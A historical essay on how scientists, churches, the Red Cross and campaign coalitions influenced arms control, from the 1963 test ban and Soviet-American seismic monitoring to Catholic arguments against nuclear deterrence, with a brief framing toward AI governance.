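# Churches, the Red Cross, Scientists and Campaigners in Arms Control, and What Their Record Suggests for AI

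## The actors, the treaties and what counts as influence

Arms control restricts the development, testing, production, stockpiling or use of weapons, usually through agreements between states. Governments negotiate these agreements and decide whether to keep them, but organisations outside government have had a part in several of the best known. Scientists' groups campaigned against nuclear tests in the atmosphere before the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain banned them in 1963. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), the Geneva body that visits prisoners of war and promotes the laws of war, pressed for the 1995 ban on blinding laser weapons. Coalitions of charities and survivors pressed for the bans on anti-personnel landmines in 1997 and on cluster munitions, which scatter many smaller explosives over an area, in 2008. Churches argued for decades against nuclear deterrence,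 which means preventing an attack by threatening unacceptable retaliation, but the nuclear-armed states still practise it. Campaigners have since tried the same methods against autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without further human intervention, and some now make demands about frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose AI models.

These organisations all have moral authority, which means they can get people to listen without force or payment because those people think them right, knowledgeable or disinterested. They do not all have it for the same reason, and the reason limits what each can do with it.

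### Why officials listen

*Who Governs the Globe?* (Avant, Finnemore and Sell, 2010) defines authority as the ability to induce deference in others. A Spanish-language summary of its opening chapter, also titled *Who governs the globe?* (Desentis, 2019), explains that people defer when they go along with a decision because they recognise the authority behind it, whether or not they like the decision. The book distinguishes five sources of authority: holding an office in an established organisation (institutional), being given a task by a higher authority (delegated), having specialised knowledge (expert), embodying certain values (principled) and having a reputation for getting things done (capacity-based).

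Churches fit the principled type most clearly. A bishop who condemns a weapon claims moral rather than technical authority, speaking for a tradition that many voters and some ministers share. Scientists have expert authority, which is strong on questions of fact and weaker beyond them. A chemist can establish how much radioactive strontium has reached children's teeth, but cannot determine through chemistry whether a country should accept that harm for its defence. The ICRC draws on several sources of authority. States gave it tasks in the Geneva Conventions, the treaties that protect victims of war. Its surgeons and delegates also see what weapons do in places that few other outsiders can reach.

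The typology is least helpful with campaign coalitions, in which many organisations act under one name for one treaty demand. Their authority is partly principled, but officials also listen because many organisations and voters support the demand, and because some of the people making it have lost limbs to the weapon. The typology's five categories include no separate one for numbers or testimony. Coalitions also depend more than the other actors on outside recognition. Schmitz (2020), in *International NGOs*, notes that international non-governmental organisations have few coercive means and typically no formal status, so they can rarely assert authority unless others regard them as legitimate.

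Pinto (2013), in *Book Review*, thinks "authority" is too grand a word for the five types. The review argues that they are only sources of influence, since states alone combine a right to rule with the power to coerce, and that some of the organisations concerned are self-appointed, with narrow constituencies or none. Pinto is surely right about government, since no army has to obey the ICRC. But this does not settle the practical question, because officials do sometimes defer to people who cannot compel them. Pinto's doubt about constituencies is a stronger objection, because an official who wants to ignore a coalition can always ask whom it represents.

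Authority of this sort is also easy to lose. In an interview for UCI School of Social Sciences' *Who governs the globe?* (2011), Avant said that such actors have to manage relationships both with the people who defer to them and with the other players whose help they need, and that cooperating with the second group can undermine their standing with the first. This is especially difficult for the ICRC, whose access to prisons and front lines depends on warring parties believing it is neutral. If it campaigns publicly against one government's weapon, it risks losing access that a coalition never had. Actors can also borrow a type of authority that they lack. Desentis cites the International Monetary Fund, which recruits economics professors from prestigious universities. Similarly, the Holy See, the central government of the Catholic Church, maintains an academy of sciences.

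### Two actors that are only loosely "non-state"

A non-state actor is an organisation that is not a government, and two of the most important actors in this history fit the term badly. The Holy See joins treaties, exchanges diplomats, has permanent observer status at the United Nations and belongs to international organisations. Vatican City State's *Partecipation in International Organizations* lists the Holy See as a member of the organisation that prepares for the nuclear test-ban treaty. Ryngaert's *The Legal Status of the Holy See* nonetheless classes it as a non-state legal person of its own kind. The Holy See is distinct from Vatican City, the small territory in Rome. Its standing comes from its position at the centre of a worldwide church, so it could act internationally without any territory.

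Unlike any other church, the Holy See can both preach to governments and sit among them at the UN. In September 2023 its secretary for relations with states, Archbishop Paul Richard Gallagher, told the high-level session of the General Assembly that merely possessing nuclear weapons is immoral and urged every state to join the treaty banning them, according to Nuclear Weapons Ban Monitor's *Holy See*.

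The ICRC is a private association under the Swiss civil code. It cannot sign the Geneva Conventions, but the states that wrote them gave it the right to visit prisoners of war and to offer its services in armed conflicts. It has also had observer status at the UN General Assembly since 1990. In weapons negotiations, its lawyers can therefore speak, circulate drafts and convene experts, but they cannot vote.

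### How states make a weapons treaty, and leave it

Delegations first negotiate and adopt a text, which fixes the wording but binds nobody. A government that then signs declares its intention to join, and international law obliges it in the meantime not to defeat the treaty's purpose. A signatory consents to the treaty's obligations by ratifying it, which means completing its own procedure, commonly a vote in parliament, and depositing a formal document. A state that missed the period for signature accedes instead, with the same effect. The treaty becomes binding only when it enters into force, some months after a set number of states have ratified it. The landmine ban needed 40 ratifications, the cluster munition ban 30 and the nuclear ban treaty 50. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996 has never entered into force because it requires ratification by 44 named states, several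 of which have withheld it.

The Holy See, for example, signed the landmine ban treaty on 4 December 1997, ratified it on 17 February 1998 and became a party on 1 March 1999, the day the treaty took effect, according to Landmine and Cluster Munition Monitor's *Mine Ban Policy* (2019).

States can also withdraw. A party to the landmine ban must give six months' notice, and if it is in an armed conflict when the six months run out, the treaty continues to bind it until the conflict ends. The cluster munition ban has the same rule. A government that fears an invasion must therefore give notice at least six months before it happens if it wants to be free of either treaty during the war. The 1963 test ban requires three months' notice and a declaration that extraordinary events have jeopardised the country's supreme interests.

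| Treaty | Text agreed | In force | Main rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Partial Test Ban Treaty | 1963 | 1963 | No nuclear explosions in the atmosphere, in outer space or under water |
| Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) | 1980 | 1983 | Framework for protocols on particular weapons |
| CCW Protocol IV | 1995 | 1998 | No use or transfer of lasers designed to blind permanently |
| Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty | 1996 | Not in force | No nuclear explosions anywhere |
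| Mine Ban Treaty | 1997 | 1999 | No use, production, stockpiling or transfer of anti-personnel mines |
| Convention on Cluster Munitions | 2008 | 2010 | The same for cluster munitions |
| Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons | 2017 | 2021 | No development, possession, use or threat of use of nuclear weapons |

The CCW needs more explanation than the other treaties because so many campaigns began there. *Regulating new tools of warfare*, a study by the Canadian disarmament organisation Project Ploughshares, traces its origin to a gap in the Geneva Conventions. The 1949 conventions dealt with who should clear mines but did not forbid them, and the protocols that states added in 1977 also did not restrict particular conventional weapons. A separate conference then produced the CCW. The convention contains only general provisions, and the restrictions are in its protocols on undetectable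 fragments, mines and booby-traps, incendiary weapons, blinding lasers and the explosive remnants of war. A state must accept at least two protocols when it joins and may decline the others.

CCW meetings adopt a text only if no participating state objects. This consensus rule gives each state a veto, which keeps the major military powers taking part but lets the least willing of them limit what can be agreed. The usual way around the rule is to take the text to a forum that votes. In 1996 India blocked the comprehensive test ban at the Conference on Disarmament in Geneva, which also works by consensus. Australia then took the text to the UN General Assembly, where a large majority adopted it, but India has never signed. Campaigners who leave a consensus forum can usually expect a similar result, a text without the objectors instead of no text at all. They also need a sponsor state, a government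 willing to adopt their demand and to convene or lead the negotiation, because a coalition cannot call a diplomatic conference by itself.

### The two legal principles behind the campaigns

Project Ploughshares separates arms control that aims at strategic stability, such as the Soviet-American agreements limiting long-range missiles, from humanitarian disarmament, which bans or restricts a weapon because of what it does to people. The two categories overlap (the 1963 test ban suited the superpowers and also responded to public fear of fallout), but the distinction explains why later campaigns based their arguments on humanitarian law, the rules on conduct in war. They relied mainly on two of its principles.

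Distinction requires fighters to tell civilians from combatants and to direct attacks only at combatants and military objectives. A weapon violates this rule if nobody can aim it at a military target or contain its effects. The ban on unnecessary suffering also protects soldiers, by forbidding weapons that injure people more than is needed to put them out of action. States applied an early form of this ban in 1868, when they renounced small exploding bullets. The campaigns against landmines and cluster munitions relied mainly on distinction, since a mine explodes whether a soldier or a child steps on it. As Project Ploughshares notes, the case against blinding lasers rested on the unnecessary suffering of combatants, which helped make a ban possible before armies had used the weapon in war.

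Neither principle decides a case on its own. A general can answer that mines in a fenced and marked field respect distinction, and the argument then depends on whether armies actually fence and mark their minefields. Petrova (2018), in *Weapons prohibitions through immanent critique*, argues that campaigners won by pressing this point. "Immanent critique" means judging a practice by the standards its own defenders profess. The campaigners accepted the laws of war as they stood and compared the military's justifications with the actual results. Petrova is arguing partly against the realist view that states ban only militarily useless weapons, and maintains that the landmine and cluster munition treaties restrained even the United States, which joined neither.

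### Two models of influence

The norm life cycle, which Finnemore and Kathryn Sikkink set out in 1998, is the most widely used account of how a standard held by a few people becomes one that most states accept. A norm, in their sense, is a shared standard of how a state ought to behave. In the first stage, emergence, "norm entrepreneurs" promote the norm by persuasion. The classic case is Henry Dunant, a Geneva businessman who saw the aftermath of the battle of Solferino in 1859. He and his colleagues had to talk commanders out of treating captured medical staff and supplies as spoils. If enough states accept the norm, a cascade follows, in which others join with little pressure at home because their leaders want to belong, to look legitimate and to be well thought of. Stigma, the reputational damage from openly using, holding or defending a condemned weapon, takes effect at this stage. In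 the last stage, internalisation, the norm becomes so ordinary that nobody argues about it, as few now argue about sparing army medics.

Support for a norm can grow slowly and then speed up sharply, as it did with women's suffrage. Twenty countries had given women the vote by 1930, some eighty years after the Seneca Falls convention of 1848, and about 48 more did so in the next twenty years. Finnemore and Sikkink put the tipping point at roughly a third of all countries. The landmine ban fits this pattern, with about 60 governments supporting a ban by May 1997 and 122 signing the treaty that December.

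However, the figure of a third describes past cases. No theory predicts when a norm will tip, and many never do. Counting states can also mislead, because the norm fails in its purpose without certain "critical" states. Britain and France were critical to the landmine ban because they produced mines. The model also has no stage for norms that decay after states have accepted them.

Margaret Keck and Sikkink, in a book of the same year on activist networks, list four tactics that campaigners use. Information politics means quickly getting credible facts, such as casualty figures from a field hospital, to the people who can use them. Symbolic politics makes a distant problem vivid through an image, a story or an event. In leverage politics, a weak group threatens its target with shame or recruits a stronger actor, such as a friendly government that can press its allies. Accountability politics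 holds a government to what it has already promised, and Petrova's immanent critique is a legal version of it. The list is a good guide to what to look for in a case, but not to which tactic, if any, moved the government.

### Five levels of influence

Claims that a campaign "succeeded" often run together quite different results. It helps to separate five levels:

- Agenda: officials take up a matter that they had ignored, for example by giving a conference a mandate to discuss it.
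- Declared position: a government changes what it publicly supports or promises.
- Treaty text: wording that the actor wanted becomes part of the law.
- Conduct: armed forces or manufacturers stop testing, using, making or storing the weapon.
- Persistence under threat: the restraint holds when a government comes to believe that its security requires the weapon.

A state can reach one level without the others. The United States showed that it felt the norm against mines when it explained at length why it still needed them in Korea, but it kept them. The Holy See, by contrast, ratified the landmine ban early, and its ratification counted towards the necessary 40 as much as that of a state with millions of mines. The Anti-Personnel Mine Ban Convention's *Holy See* records that the state declared no stockpile in its first report, in August 1999, and has never reported any mined land. Its ratification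 added a party to the treaty without changing what any soldier did. The Holy See may well have influenced other governments by joining, but its own signature is no evidence of that.

Even when a government changes its conduct after signing a treaty, the campaign may not have caused the change. An army that destroys its mines may have planned to retire them anyway, as realists would predict. Crediting the campaign requires a counterfactual, a reasoned estimate of what the government would have done without it. Evidence for that estimate can come from the timing of a decision, officials' records, or how states treated similar weapons that nobody campaigned against.

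Project Ploughshares is too quick to conclude that the Million Faces petition "worked" because an Arms Trade Treaty followed it. The petition, then the largest photo petition ever made, was a collection of photographs that campaigners for controls on the arms trade delivered to the UN Secretary-General. But the same study traces the treaty back to a 1978 General Assembly resolution, a code of conduct that Nobel peace laureates proposed in 1997, and more than a decade of further work inside and outside the UN. The photographs may have mattered a good deal, but to show this, one would have to find a government that changed its position because of them, or a reason to think that the negotiations would have stalled without them.

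## How scientists helped to restrict nuclear testing

Scientists first tried to restrain the use of nuclear weapons before anyone had exploded one, and they failed. In June 1945 seven members of the Metallurgical Laboratory in Chicago, part of the secret American project that built the atomic bomb, wrote to the War Department about how the weapon would affect international relations. Franck, Hughes and colleagues (1945) argued in *The Franck Report* that the United States could not keep its monopoly, since physicists abroad already knew the basic science. They estimated that other countries would need three or four years to overcome the American head start, which was about right, as the Soviet Union tested its first bomb in August 1949. They thought that only an international agreement with real controls could protect American cities, and that a surprise attack on Japan would destroy the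 trust such an agreement required. They therefore proposed to show the bomb first to representatives of the United Nations, in a desert or on a barren island. If the government saw little hope of an agreement, they doubted that even a demonstration was wise, because it would start the arms race sooner.

James Franck took the report to Washington on 12 June. According to the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *The Franck Report* (2017), an aide told him, falsely, that Secretary of War Henry Stimson was away, and it is uncertain whether Stimson ever saw it. A committee advising Stimson had already recommended using the bomb without warning. On 16 June the committee's panel of senior physicists rejected the idea of a demonstration. Compton, Lawrence and colleagues (1945) wrote in *Recommendations on the Immediate Use of Nuclear Weapons* that they could propose no demonstration likely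 to end the war, and they disclaimed any special competence in political or military problems.

The physicist Leo Szilard then tried to reach President Truman directly. In *A Petition to the President of the United States* (Szilard, 1945), he and 69 co-signers asked for less than Franck had. They wanted Truman to rule out atomic attacks unless the United States had published detailed surrender terms and Japan had refused them. According to the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Leo Szilard's Fight to Stop the Bomb* (2016), the petition went up the chain of command to General Leslie Groves, the head of the project, who did not send it to Stimson's office until August. An assistant filed it as secret, and neither Stimson nor Truman saw it before the bombing of Hiroshima. The army had stopped the petition from circulating at the Oak Ridge plant in Tennessee, and at Los Alamos Robert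 Oppenheimer had talked Edward Teller out of collecting signatures.

Secrecy explains much of this failure. The scientists could not appeal to the public, to Congress or even to most of their own colleagues, so a few unsympathetic officials were enough to stop them. They also disagreed among themselves, and the most eminent had advised the government to do what it was already inclined to do. Physicists also had no special authority on the main question, which was how to end a war and deal with the Soviet Union afterwards. Eugene Rabinowitch, who drafted most of the Franck Report, later remembered feeling surrounded by "a kind of soundproof wall". He edited the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, which the Chicago scientists founded in 1945 to reach the public, until he died in 1973.

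### Measuring what fallout did

Nuclear tests gave scientists a better subject because they raised a factual question that scientists could answer and that parents cared about. In 1954 an American hydrogen bomb test in the Pacific, code-named Bravo, exploded with almost twice the expected force. Radioactive debris from the explosion, known as fallout, fell on the crew of a Japanese fishing boat, one of whom died. *The Making of the Limited Test Ban Treaty, 1958-1963* (Burr and Montford, 2003) reproduces a military analysis that found hazardous contamination over some 5,000 square miles. The Atomic Energy Commission, which built American nuclear weapons, denied that testing harmed anyone's health, although its own internal studies had raised concerns about strontium-90 in food.

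Strontium-90 is a radioactive product of nuclear explosions that behaves chemically like calcium. The Committee for Nuclear Information, a group of scientists and citizens in St. Louis, explained its path in a booklet, *Baby Tooth Survey*. The explosion lifts it into the stratosphere, and rain and snow gradually bring it down. Plants absorb it from the soil, cows eat the plants, and children drink the milk, which supplied about half of the strontium-90 in the human diet. The body then builds it into bones and teeth. *Incisors in the heartland* (Mangano, 2011) adds that strontium-90 has a half-life of 28.7 years and that its radiation can penetrate the bone marrow, where blood cells form.

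The Atomic Energy Commission had been measuring strontium in bones from autopsies, without asking the families and largely without the public's knowledge. In August 1958 the biochemist Herman Kalckar suggested in *Nature* that researchers could collect milk teeth instead, since children shed them anyway. The St. Louis committee took up the idea that December. Volunteers handed out forms through schools, libraries and drugstores, parents supplied details about the child, and donors received a button reading "I Gave My Tooth to Science". A laboratory at Washington University's dental school measured the strontium with a $197,454 grant from the US Public Health Service. The committee collected almost 15,000 teeth in the first year and almost 300,000 by the end, according to Washington University's *St. Louis Baby Tooth Survey, 1959-1970*.

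Louise Reiss, the physician who directed the survey, published its early results in *Science* in 1961. Her paper, *Strontium-90 Absorption by Deciduous Teeth*, drew on 20,439 teeth and showed that teeth and bones developing in the same environment take up strontium and calcium in the same ratio. Researchers could therefore use shed teeth to learn how much strontium had entered living children's bones. Over the whole survey, strontium-90 levels in the teeth rose and fell with the bomb tests. Washington University in St. Louis reports a hundredfold increase for children born between 1945 and 1965, while Mangano reports a fiftyfold increase between those born in 1950 and those born in 1963.

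Neither of these figures can have influenced the 1963 treaty, though people often cite them as if they had. A child born in 1963 began losing teeth in about 1969. The evidence available to politicians in 1963 came from children born in the 1950s, whose strontium-90 levels were rising but had not peaked. The survey also measured only exposure, and CounterPunch's *Nuclear Fallout and Baby Teeth* (2022) points out that the original researchers never studied the health effects. Mangano's group later found more than twice as much strontium-90 in the teeth of donors who had died of cancer by the age of 50 as in the teeth of healthy donors, but he calls such results inconclusive.

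Many of the committee's members opposed testing, but the committee itself never took a position for or against it. This restraint probably helped the committee, because it made it hard for officials to dismiss its numbers as propaganda. One of its scientific advisers, the physician Eric Reiss, did present the results to the Senate in support of the treaty.

Linus Pauling, a Nobel Prize-winning chemist, was more openly political. In 1957 he drafted an appeal for an international agreement to stop nuclear tests, with help from Barry Commoner, who later co-founded the St. Louis committee. In January 1958 he gave the UN Secretary-General the signatures of more than 9,000 scientists from over forty countries. Few of them specialized in radiation, so the petition was weak evidence about fallout, but it was much better evidence that concern about testing extended well beyond a few dissidents, which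 the Atomic Energy Commission's supporters disputed. In a January 1962 letter to President Kennedy, which the Zinn Education Project's *This Day in History* reproduces, Pauling argued that the United States did not need more atmospheric tests because it had already tested about twice as often as the Soviet Union and still had a great lead, but Kennedy resumed them that spring.

### From protest to the 1963 treaty

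Public concern had reached the White House well before Kennedy took office. In 1954 President Eisenhower complained to his National Security Council that "everybody seems to think that we're skunks, saber-rattlers and warmongers". In September 1956 he asked officials to study a test ban because of what he called "the rising concern of people everywhere" about radiation, as History News Network's *The Anniversary the Media--and President Bush--Ignored* records. But the Pentagon and the Atomic Energy Commission opposed a halt, and Eisenhower was reluctant to overrule them.

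Scientists who advised the government gave President Eisenhower grounds to offer a halt to nuclear testing. After the Soviet Union launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite, in 1957, he set up a White House committee of science advisers. The physicist Hans Bethe led a panel that reported in March 1958 that a ban would leave the United States ahead in nearly all classes of weapon, and that monitoring stations, inspections and overflights could detect most cheating. That summer, Soviet and Western experts met in Geneva and agreed on a network of about 170 control posts. They expected it to detect atmospheric explosions down to one kiloton (1,000 tons of TNT) and 90 percent of underground explosions down to five kilotons. The day after they finished, Eisenhower offered to stop testing for a year if the other nuclear powers did too. The three nuclear powers began a moratorium that autumn,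 which lasted until the Soviet Union resumed testing in September 1961.

According to the Arms Control Association's *The Power of Women Strike for Peace*, Kennedy's science adviser, Jerome Wiesner, credited Women Strike for Peace, the Committee for a Sane Nuclear Policy (SANE) and Pauling with persuading Kennedy to support the treaty, rather than the arms controllers inside government. In the American Archive of Public Broadcasting's *War and Peace in the Nuclear Age; Interview with Jerome Wiesner, 1986*, Wiesner recalled women marching around the White House day after day. He also described a rainy afternoon in the Oval Office when Kennedy asked where the fallout went, and Wiesner told him that the rain washed it down. Kennedy looked out of the window, asked whether it was coming down there, and then sat for a long time without speaking.

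But in the same 1986 interview, Wiesner said that the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962 "really set the stage", because both leaders had faced the possibility of nuclear war and the risks of a test ban now looked small. An essayist in The New York Review of Books likewise doubted that public opinion alone would have produced the treaty. Kennedy also had a strategic motive, as Burr and Montford's documents show that he wanted to slow the spread of nuclear weapons, above all to China. In his *Televised Address on Nuclear Test Ban Treaty* (1963), he gave fallout as one reason for the treaty, along with national security, lower tension and fewer nuclear states. He still used the campaigners' language, speaking of "children and grandchildren with cancer in their bones, with leukemia in their blood".

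The crisis explains the timing of the treaty better than its contents. The United States had already proposed a ban limited to the atmosphere, space and the oceans in 1959, 1961 and 1962, and Khrushchev kept rejecting it until the late spring of 1963. Fear of fallout had made governments most eager to be seen ending atmospheric tests. These tests were also the easiest to detect from abroad, so banning them did not require the inspections on Soviet soil that Khrushchev hated. The campaign therefore deserves substantial credit for putting a ban on the agenda and keeping it there through the failed talks, but less for the final decision. The writer Norman Cousins, a founder of SANE, is a partial exception. He carried private messages between Kennedy and Khrushchev after the crisis, and Wittner, in *Looking Back*, considers his role critical to the treaty.

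The Joint Chiefs of Staff, whose opposition would have defeated the treaty in the Senate, accepted it on the condition that testing continue and monitoring improve. The Senate then approved it by 80 votes to 19.

After the treaty, testing moved underground and continued at much the same rate. Burr and Montford count 231 atmospheric tests by the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain from 1953 to 1958, nearly 40 a year, and more than 200 tests by the two superpowers in 1961 and 1962 alone. In *The Politics of Verification*, van der Vink and Paine (1993) count about 220 American and 278 Soviet underground explosions between 1976 and 1990, or some 36 a year. France and China, which never signed, continued testing in the atmosphere, China until 1980. The treaty was a success for public health but did little to slow weapons development. It may even have made a full ban harder to obtain. Public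 pressure declined once people no longer worried about fallout, according to PeaceVoice's *From the Partial Test Ban Treaty to a Nuclear Weapons-Free World*.

### Private contact between rival experts

While Pauling and the St. Louis committee addressed the public, other scientists focused on talking with their counterparts on the other side of the Cold War. In July 1955 the philosopher Bertrand Russell released a manifesto that Albert Einstein had signed shortly before his death. The eleven signatories, nearly all scientists, warned that a war with hydrogen bombs might end the human race and called on scientists to meet and assess the danger. Twenty-two scientists met in 1957 in Pugwash, a village in Nova Scotia, and the Pugwash conferences became a regular meeting place for Soviet and Western experts. Participants attended as individuals and met in private, so they could test ideas without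 committing their governments, although Soviet scientists were not fully independent because they needed official permission to attend. Many participants on both sides also advised their governments, which made the talks useful.

The best case for the scientists' influence concerns defences against ballistic missiles. In the mid-1960s most Soviet officials thought such defences were obviously good because they would save lives. American scientists argued that they were dangerous. A country might be tempted to strike first if it could shoot down the missiles its rival had left to retaliate with. Fearing this, the rival would build enough extra missiles to overwhelm the defence, and both sides would spend more without being safer. The American physicists Jack Ruina and Murray Gell-Mann presented this argument at a Pugwash meeting in India in 1964, and Soviet participants initially resisted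 it. As late as 1967 the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, rejected it when American leaders made it at a summit. Five years later the two governments signed the Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty, which limited each to two small defensive sites, and they later reduced the limit to one.

In 1992, the political scientist Emanuel Adler attributed the change to an "epistemic community", a network of experts who share beliefs about how something works and what policy should follow. In his account, American strategists and scientists worked out the theory of arms control around 1960, persuaded parts of their own government and then spread the ideas to Soviet colleagues. Matthew Evangelista's *Unarmed Forces* (1999) gives more weight to the Soviet side. Evangelista argues that the Soviet system made it hard for scientists to get a hearing, but that those who reached the leadership could change policy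 quickly because few other institutions could block them. Their influence was fragile because it depended on a few people at the top.

Neither account rules out the simpler explanation that missile defences were expensive and did not work well. Moscow also had reason to fear an American system better than its own. But the personal contacts can explain why Soviet leaders came to see a limit on defence as a security gain when they had recently found the idea perverse. Cost cannot explain this change, because a government that merely lacked money could have cancelled its own system without negotiating a treaty. The treaty's limits lasted thirty years, until the United States withdrew in 2002 to build defences against smaller nuclear states.

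### Showing that a ban could be checked

Verification became the main stated obstacle to a complete test ban in January 1959, when the American government announced new data suggesting that underground explosions were much harder to tell from earthquakes than the Geneva experts had thought. The data were misleading because Air Force analysts had overestimated the number of small Soviet earthquakes, and their work was so highly classified that it took several years for anyone to find the mistake. By then the negotiations were stuck on how many inspections to allow each year. The Americans would consider six or even five, and the Soviets offered two or three. Wiesner later said that most of his colleagues never expected to carry out even one.

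In 1985 the Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev stopped testing and invited the United States to do the same. The Reagan administration refused, partly because it said nobody could verify a ban. The Natural Resources Defense Council (NRDC), an American environmental group, set out to test that claim. On 28 May 1986 it agreed with the Soviet Academy of Sciences to place three seismic stations, which record vibrations in the ground, around each country's main test site. In July American seismologists installed the first instruments in Kazakhstan, near Semipalatinsk. NRDC's *Nuclear Test Ban Verification Project Status Report* (1986) puts the first-year cost at $2.4 million and predicts that permanent instruments, in boreholes 300 feet deep, would detect explosions on the test site as small as a few tons. In September 1987 the joint team set off three large chemical explosions in the region to measure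 how sensitive the stations were.

The Soviet Union was not testing when the stations opened, so they had no nuclear explosions to record in their first months. Their most important result was political. American officials had long assumed that Moscow would never admit foreign monitors, but it had now let Americans place seismometers beside its most important test site. The scientific results mattered too. Seismic waves travel more efficiently through the rock of Kazakhstan than through the hot rock under Nevada, so a formula based on Nevada overestimates the size of explosions in Kazakhstan. Van der Vink and Paine illustrate the effect with an American test in Alaska, where the rock also transmits waves well. The explosion was 80 kilotons, but the Nevada formula gave 300. A similar error lay behind American charges that the Soviet Union had broken the 150-kiloton limit the two countries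 agreed in 1974. After correction, all of the Soviet tests fell within the scatter expected from explosions under the limit.

Congress reacted faster than the administration. In August 1986 the House of Representatives voted to cut off money for a year for all but the smallest tests. NRDC attributes the vote to moderates such as Les Aspin, who saw the project as a possible sign that Soviet attitudes to verification had changed. Negotiators from the two chambers then dropped the measure. The administration would admit Soviet seismologists to the proposed American sites only if they also watched a demonstration of its preferred method for measuring explosions. The two governments later agreed on detailed verification rules, and in 1990 the Senate unanimously approved the 1974 treaty. Amramina and Pilipenko's Russian history of the project, *Советско-американский проект*, credits it with helping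 to get the talks moving again.

The United States still kept testing until 1992, six years after the stations opened. By then the Soviet Union had collapsed, and Congress imposed a moratorium after Russia and France had stopped. Van der Vink and Paine conclude that verification had never been the main obstacle, and that successive administrations used uncertainty about it to avoid discussing whether they wanted to stop developing weapons. If they are right, the seismologists removed an excuse, and officials who wanted to keep testing had to defend that choice openly.

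### Did governments take only the advice that suited them?

A sceptic can find plenty of support in these cases. The government ignored the scientists of 1945, who wanted it to give up an advantage in wartime. In 1963 it accepted a ban that left its laboratories free to test underground. The 150-kiloton limit also had little to do with science. According to van der Vink and Paine, the director of the American arms control agency recommended 75 kilotons and Nixon proposed 100 in Moscow, but his negotiators raised the figure to 150 overnight because the Secretary of Defense insisted on it. Seismic stations abroad could easily have monitored any of the three limits.

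In 1958 Eisenhower's government did not know whether a halt to nuclear testing would serve its interests, contrary to what the objection assumes. Teller and Lewis Strauss, the former head of the Atomic Energy Commission, told Eisenhower that national security required more tests. Bethe's panel told him that a halt would preserve the American lead. Both were expert advice. Eisenhower was tired of being called a warmonger and so had a reason to prefer the panel's advice, but he could hardly have acted on it if nobody had done the technical work behind it. When Strauss protested against the moratorium, Eisenhower replied that the commission's position "offered no prospect except an arms race into the indefinite future".

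Kennedy's decision to resume atmospheric testing in 1962 shows how easily that kind of influence could fail. Wiesner told him that the laboratories could build any essential weapon in the planned tests without testing it. He recalled that Kennedy knew a refusal to test would have strengthened America's moral position. But the military, the laboratories, Congress and the newspapers were all pressing Kennedy to test, and he concluded that holding out would do him too much political damage at home, a judgment Wiesner did not dispute in retrospect.

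## How churches challenged nuclear deterrence

Churches asked whether a government may threaten to do something that it would be wrong to do, since nuclear deterrence depends on such a threat. The scientists who campaigned against testing argued mostly about facts, such as how much strontium a child had absorbed or how small an explosion a seismometer could detect, but no measurement could settle the churches' question. Christians argued about it throughout the Cold War, and in the early 1980s their argument began to worry the White House and divide the Dutch government.

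### The argument against the threat

The case against deterrence has three premises:

1. It is always wrong to kill civilians deliberately.
2. If an act is wrong, it is also wrong to intend it, even on the condition that an enemy strikes first.
3. Deterrence works only if a government really intends to destroy the enemy's cities in reply to an attack.

If all three are true, deterrence is wrong even if nobody fires a missile. The American Catholic bishops came close to this conclusion in 1976, when they wrote that it was "wrong to threaten to attack" civilians as part of a strategy of deterrence. Time's *Bishops and the Bomb* traces the statement to the traditional teaching that intending an evil act is as wrong as committing it.

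Few defenders of deterrence wanted to dispute the rule against killing civilians, so many of them disputed the claim that deterrence targeted cities. Reagan administration officials told the National Conference of Catholic Bishops that the United States did not target the Soviet population as such. The bishops replied in *The Challenge of Peace* (1983) that this did not settle the matter. American planners had identified 60 military targets inside Moscow alone, and officials admitted that a large exchange confined to military targets would kill almost as many people as a deliberate attack on cities. Even if those deaths were unintended, the bishops thought them far out of proportion to any legitimate aim.

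A government could also bluff by keeping the weapons and threatening to use them while secretly resolving never to do so. The political scientist William O'Brien objected that deterrence fails without a credible intention to act. If the secret were well kept, the threat might still be credible, but a bluffing president would need thousands of officers who really intended to launch, because they would have to train to do so on command.

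Although the bishops did not condemn deterrence, they insisted that people must refuse to intend evil "even to save our own lives". They therefore rejected the most tempting reply to the argument, which is that its second premise is too strict. According to that reply, the threat may be the least bad thing a government can do if it prevents a war that would kill hundreds of millions and the people making it hope never to carry it out.

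### From conditional acceptance to condemnation

Pope John XXIII called for a ban on nuclear weapons in *Pacem in Terris* ("Peace on Earth"), published in April 1963, six months after the Cuban missile crisis. He wanted states to reduce their stockpiles equally and simultaneously, which left open whether they could rely on the remaining weapons in the meantime. In 1965 the Second Vatican Council, an assembly of the world's Catholic bishops, condemned the indiscriminate destruction of cities but made no specific moral judgment on deterrence. In June 1982 Pope John Paul II wrote in a message to the United Nations that deterrence based on balance could "still be judged morally acceptable", though only as a step towards disarmament.

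The American bishops built their 1983 letter on that sentence. They accepted deterrence on three conditions: it must serve only to prevent others from using nuclear weapons, aim at a sufficient arsenal rather than a superior one, and lead towards disarmament. This did not really answer the argument about intention. The bishops ruled out starting a nuclear war or attacking cities, and they doubted that any nuclear exchange could stay limited, so it is hard to see what threat they were accepting. An early draft had allowed retaliation against military targets, but they dropped the passage after deciding that any exchange would escalate. Joseph Bernardin, the archbishop of Chicago who chaired the drafting committee, admitted that the next version was ambiguous. The ambiguity probably helped him, because pacifist bishops and bishops who ministered to soldiers could vote for the same text.

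The Church could also withdraw acceptance given on these terms. According to Crisis Magazine's *The Apostolic Mission of Catholic Bishops in the Political Order*, the bishops said in 1979 that they would tolerate possession of nuclear weapons as the lesser evil while negotiations made progress, but that if hope of progress disappeared, the Church would almost certainly have to condemn possession as well. By 1993, according to USCCB's *Excerpts on Building Cooperative Security Special Problems from the Harvest of Justice*, some people were citing the nuclear powers' apparent unwillingness to disarm as a reason to withdraw the acceptance. In November 2017, shortly after the Holy See ratified the UN treaty banning nuclear weapons, Pope Francis said that possession itself "is to be firmly condemned". Davenport (2017), in *Pope Condemns Having Nuclear Weapons*, reports that he had never firmly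 condemned possession before.

In *Address of His Holiness Pope Francis to Participants in the International Symposium* (2017), Francis added the risk of an accidental detonation to the argument about intention. This point holds regardless of the dispute about bluffing and targets, since a weapon can explode by accident even if its owner would never use it.

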